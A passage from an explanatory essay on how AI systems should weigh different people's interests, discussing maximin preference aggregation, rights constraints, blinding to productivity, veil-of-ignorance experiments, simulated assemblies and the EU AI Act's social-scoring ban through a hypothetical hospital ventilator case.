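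In a small test, 80% of the ratings favoured positive text and 20% favoured short text. Ordinary training produced positive but long text, while the maximin method produced text that was positive and short. In a larger test, GPT-4 simulated raters from two groups. When the groups were the same size, a single reward model predicted 70% of the second group's choices correctly. When the first group was ten times as large, its accuracy on the second group fell to 42%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

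GPT-4 then compared the trained models' answers with those of the original model. After ordinary training on the ten-to-one mixture, the trained model's answers won 55% of the comparisons by the majority's standards and 45% by the minority's. After maximin training, they won 57.5% and 60%. The minority gained without any sign that the majority lost, but the test used only 50 questions and no human raters.

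The method protects groups of raters with distinctive preferences. It would not help Carl if nobody like him rated answers, or if the other members of his group were doing well. Like any use of maximin, it depends on where each group's scale starts, so designers must decide when two groups are equally well served.

*MPO* (2025), a later proposal for combining different preferences, shows that maximin generalises the weighted sum. The lowest of several scores equals their weighted average when all the weight is on the lowest-scoring group. Maximin therefore still uses weights, but the weights change as the groups' scores change. The paper adds that both approaches have notable practical limitations.

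Developers could also change who rates the answers. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests choosing raters most directly affected by a possible harm, or giving all the weight to whoever objects most strongly. Affected people often know more about the harm, so choosing them could improve the AI's information as well as its priorities. But a rule that follows the strongest objection gives people a reason to exaggerate.

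### Rights that the AI may not trade away

Instead of giving anyone extra weight, a designer could rule out certain actions:

maximise W(a), choosing only actions a for which Vᵢ(a) = 0 for every person i

W(a) is the total welfare that action a produces, and Vᵢ(a) is 1 if the action violates person i's rights and 0 otherwise. The constraint rules out violations however large the gain in welfare. If the objective instead subtracted 1,000 units for each violation, the AI would still violate someone's rights to gain 1,001 units.

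The list of rights determines whom this protects. A right not to be killed would stop the AI from taking Carl's organs to save other patients. It would not change the division of care in the first row of the table, because giving someone less care is not killing them. A right to an equal chance of getting the ventilator would protect Ben, Carl and Dina. A right not to receive less care because of one's group would protect Dina but not Ben or Carl.

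*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* gives an example of such a right in AI training. Most users might enjoy a model that can reproduce copyrighted stories, but developers could let copyright holders veto this, no matter how many users want it. The paper also argues that an AI assistant should promote its user's interests only within limits that prevent harm to others.

If rights are constraints on what the AI may do, it must sometimes accept a much worse outcome. It may not violate one person's rights even to prevent someone else from committing five similar violations. Rights can also conflict, so that every available action violates somebody's. Few actions are free of risk, and a rule that allowed no chance of killing a patient would forbid surgery. The designer could allow actions with a risk of death of up to 1 in 100,000, but a million actions at that limit would be expected to kill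 ten people. Choosing the limit means trading lives against other benefits, which the constraint was supposed to prevent.

### Keeping productivity out of the decision

The ministry could also forbid the AI to use estimates of how productive people are. If M is a patient's medical information, P is an estimate of her productivity and f is the AI's decision, the requirement is

f(M, P) = f(M, P′) for any two estimates P and P′

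The decision must never change if only the estimate changes. *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* discusses this kind of deliberate ignorance in people, institutions and machines, and is inspired by Rawls's original position.

If the AI counted only the patients' own gains, Carl and Dina would get 31 units each, the same as Ann. But Ben's share would fall from 19 units to 8, because his contribution had made up for his poor response to care. The ministry could also forbid estimates of conversion efficiency, which would give everyone 25 units. However, an AI with no information about who benefits from treatment would also give it to people whom treatment could not help. Ignoring contribution also harms other people, such as the patients whom a nurse would have treated in an epidemic.

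#### Proxies

As Ted's tool for screening job applications showed, removing information does little if the AI can infer it from something else. Suppose 80% of patients have jobs in one district and 20% do in another of the same size. An AI that knew only where patients lived could guess whether they had jobs and be right 80% of the time. Guessing would help it as long as its objective rewarded contribution. Taking contribution out of the objective is therefore safer than only hiding data about it.

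Even then, an AI trained on past medical decisions can reproduce their biases, as the models that recommended more scans for richer patients may have done. Auditors can look for this by comparing how the AI treats employed and unemployed patients with the same medical needs, but they need the employment data that the ministry has hidden from the AI. Without this data, the ministry could not tell whether the ban was working. It could collect the data and keep it in a file that only auditors can open.

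### Choosing a principle without knowing one's position

People who know which rule would benefit them have a reason to choose that rule. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) tested which rule people choose for an AI when they don't know which would benefit them. In five online studies with 2,508 participants, each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees for a bonus, with help from an AI assistant. The other three members were computer bots, although in most of the studies participants believed the bots were people.

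The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four fields, some with many more trees than others. The participant then chose the AI's principle, which was either to help the members with the poorest fields or to collect as many trees as possible by helping those with the richest. Some participants chose behind what Rawls called a veil of ignorance, before they knew which field was theirs, and the others chose after they knew.

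Participants behind the veil chose to help the worst off more often in four of the five studies. The effect is an odds ratio, where 1 would mean no difference:

| Study | What was different | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic version, 239 participants | 9.3 |
| 2 | Larger version, 890 participants | 2.6 |
| 3 | Participants harvested trees in a live video game | 2.2 |
| 4 | Participants knew that the others were bots | 4.5 |
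| 5 | Neutral labels, "Principle A" and "Principle B" | No significant effect |

For example, an odds ratio of 2.6 would raise the share of people who choose to help the worst off from 40% to 63%. The first study's figure is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 to 37.6.

The researchers also asked participants what they would choose in a further, hypothetical round with a new field. Some people who had chosen to help the worst off, and had benefited from this, now had a rich field and would lose by choosing the same principle again. In the second study, 66% of those who had first chosen behind the veil still chose it, compared with 30% of those who had known their position. Among people who had chosen to maximise the harvest and then moved to a poor field, only 29% of those from behind the veil and 33% of the others chose that principle again.

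Harsanyi and Rawls disagreed about how people would choose behind the veil of ignorance, and these results are closer to Rawls's prediction. In the first study, attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while mentions of fairness in people's explanations accounted for 51%. These figures count against a claim Rawls's critics often make, that people help the worst off only because they fear being among them. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because participants explained their choices afterwards and may have given a reason that sounded respectable.

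The experiments test sympathy for someone in Ben's position better than for someone in Carl's. A tree-harvesting AI achieved less in a poor field, much as care achieves less for Ben. But nobody's harvest benefited anyone else in the group, so participants never had to decide whether a person's usefulness to others should count. The poor fields were also plainly a matter of luck, and people might be less generous to someone they think could work but doesn't.

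Participants could choose only between two principles. Weidinger and colleagues suggest testing a mixture, since earlier experiments about dividing income found support for it. The mixture is the guaranteed minimum described above, which secures something for the worst off and then maximises the total.

### Asking a simulated assembly

A citizens' assembly could choose principles by discussion, with members who know their own positions. In the experiment mentioned earlier, Mazeika and colleagues tried to give a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the preferences of such an assembly. Retraining raised the model's agreement with the assembly's majority from 73.2% to 90.6% of test questions. These questions were not among the 10,196 used for training, so the model had not just memorised the answers. The researchers also report that its political bias decreased, but they do not give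 its exchange rates between lives after retraining.

For each question, the researchers used a larger language model to simulate six Americans instead of asking real citizens. They took the six people's ages, jobs, incomes and other details from US census records, and assigned each person at random to the Democrats or the Republicans. The simulated citizens voted without discussing the question. If four preferred the first option, the researchers trained the small model to choose it two-thirds of the time.

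The experiment shows that developers can move a model's stated preferences towards a chosen target. It gives little evidence about what a real assembly would want, because the larger model may have relied on stereotypes of how a cleaner or a Republican thinks. Six people are also too few to represent minorities, since a group that makes up 5% of the population would be missing from about 74% of randomly chosen panels of that size. A perfectly representative assembly could still vote to give Carl less.

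### Should an AI maximise anyone's combined preferences?

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues against making humanity's combined preferences the target. Some of its reasons concern measurement. For example, people's preferences, welfare and moral views can differ, it is difficult to compare one person with another, and even one person may be unable to rank two options.

A single AI that tried to satisfy everyone would also have to gather and use far more information than it could handle, which is the problem that defeated central planners. Companies and governments have little incentive to build an impartial AI. If one of them gained enough control to run the world's economy, it would be more likely to impose its own values.

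The paper proposes many AI systems, each following norms that suit its role. A self-driving car would obey the rules of the road, and an assistant would help its user without harming others. The people affected would negotiate these norms. They could do so without agreeing on one ranking of all outcomes, just as people with different religions can agree on a speed limit.

This is a good reason not to give one system authority over everything. But even a hospital AI with a narrow role must decide who gets the ventilator. "Treat patients by medical need" does not settle the choice when two people need it equally, and any further rule for choosing between them favours someone. A lottery avoids ranking the patients, but treating the nurse first might save more lives. The paper accepts that avoiding a severe illness should count for more than avoiding the inconvenience of a mask, so it does not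 reject every comparison between people.

Negotiation also raises Gauthier's problem, since the paper recommends its approach partly because self-interested parties can all benefit from it. Carl has nothing to offer these parties, so he would need a vote, a legal right or a trustee who could reject norms that left him out.

### What European law forbids

The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI to score people. According to guidelines from the European Commission, the ban on "social scoring" in Article 5(1)(c) applies only if all three of these conditions hold:

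- Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system evaluates or classifies people or groups "over a certain period of time". It does so on the basis of their social behaviour, or of personal or personality characteristics that are known, inferred or predicted.
- The resulting score leads, or could lead, to detrimental or unfavourable treatment. That treatment must either occur in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or be unjustified or disproportionate to the people's behaviour or its gravity.

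The guidelines list income, profession, health and performance at work among personal characteristics, so a productivity score could qualify. The ban covers companies as well as governments. It can apply even when a human makes the final decision, if the AI's score plays a large enough part. It can also protect people whom discrimination law does not, since that law covers only certain groups, such as those defined by age, sex or ethnic origin.

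In its guidelines, the European Commission gives an example of a prohibited use of AI that resembles the Austrian job-seeker model. A public agency uses AI to decide which unemployed people should get support. Their age and education are relevant, but the agency also uses their marital status and data on chronic diseases or addiction, which have no apparent connection to the purpose. An agency might reply that a chronic disease does affect someone's chance of finding work, so the case could depend on what counts as a connection.

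The ban still allows many kinds of scoring. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that credit scoring, insurance risk scoring and fraud detection can remain lawful if they use relevant data for a legitimate purpose and treat people proportionately. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025 and authorities have been able to enforce it since 2 August 2025, but the Forum knew of no enforcement action as of early 2026. AlgorithmWatch, which monitors automated decision-making, gives the maximum fine as €35 million or, for companies, 7% of annual turnover.

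Carl would probably have the strongest case. If a hospital gave him less care because of a score based on years of employment records, it would be using data from work to treat him worse in medicine. Dina could object that the AI had predicted one of her characteristics from her group and that this didn't justify how she was treated. Ben would have more difficulty, because the hospital would be using medical data for a medical decision. None of them could rely on the Act's separate ban on exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation unless the system also distorted their behaviour and caused significant harm.

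Data protection law covers some scoring that the ban does not. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that organisations generally may not collect personal data for one purpose and use it for an incompatible one. The EU's Court of Justice has also ruled that people can ask for meaningful information about how an automated decision used their data. Dina could use that right to discover the AI's mistake about her group, if she knew an AI had made the decision.
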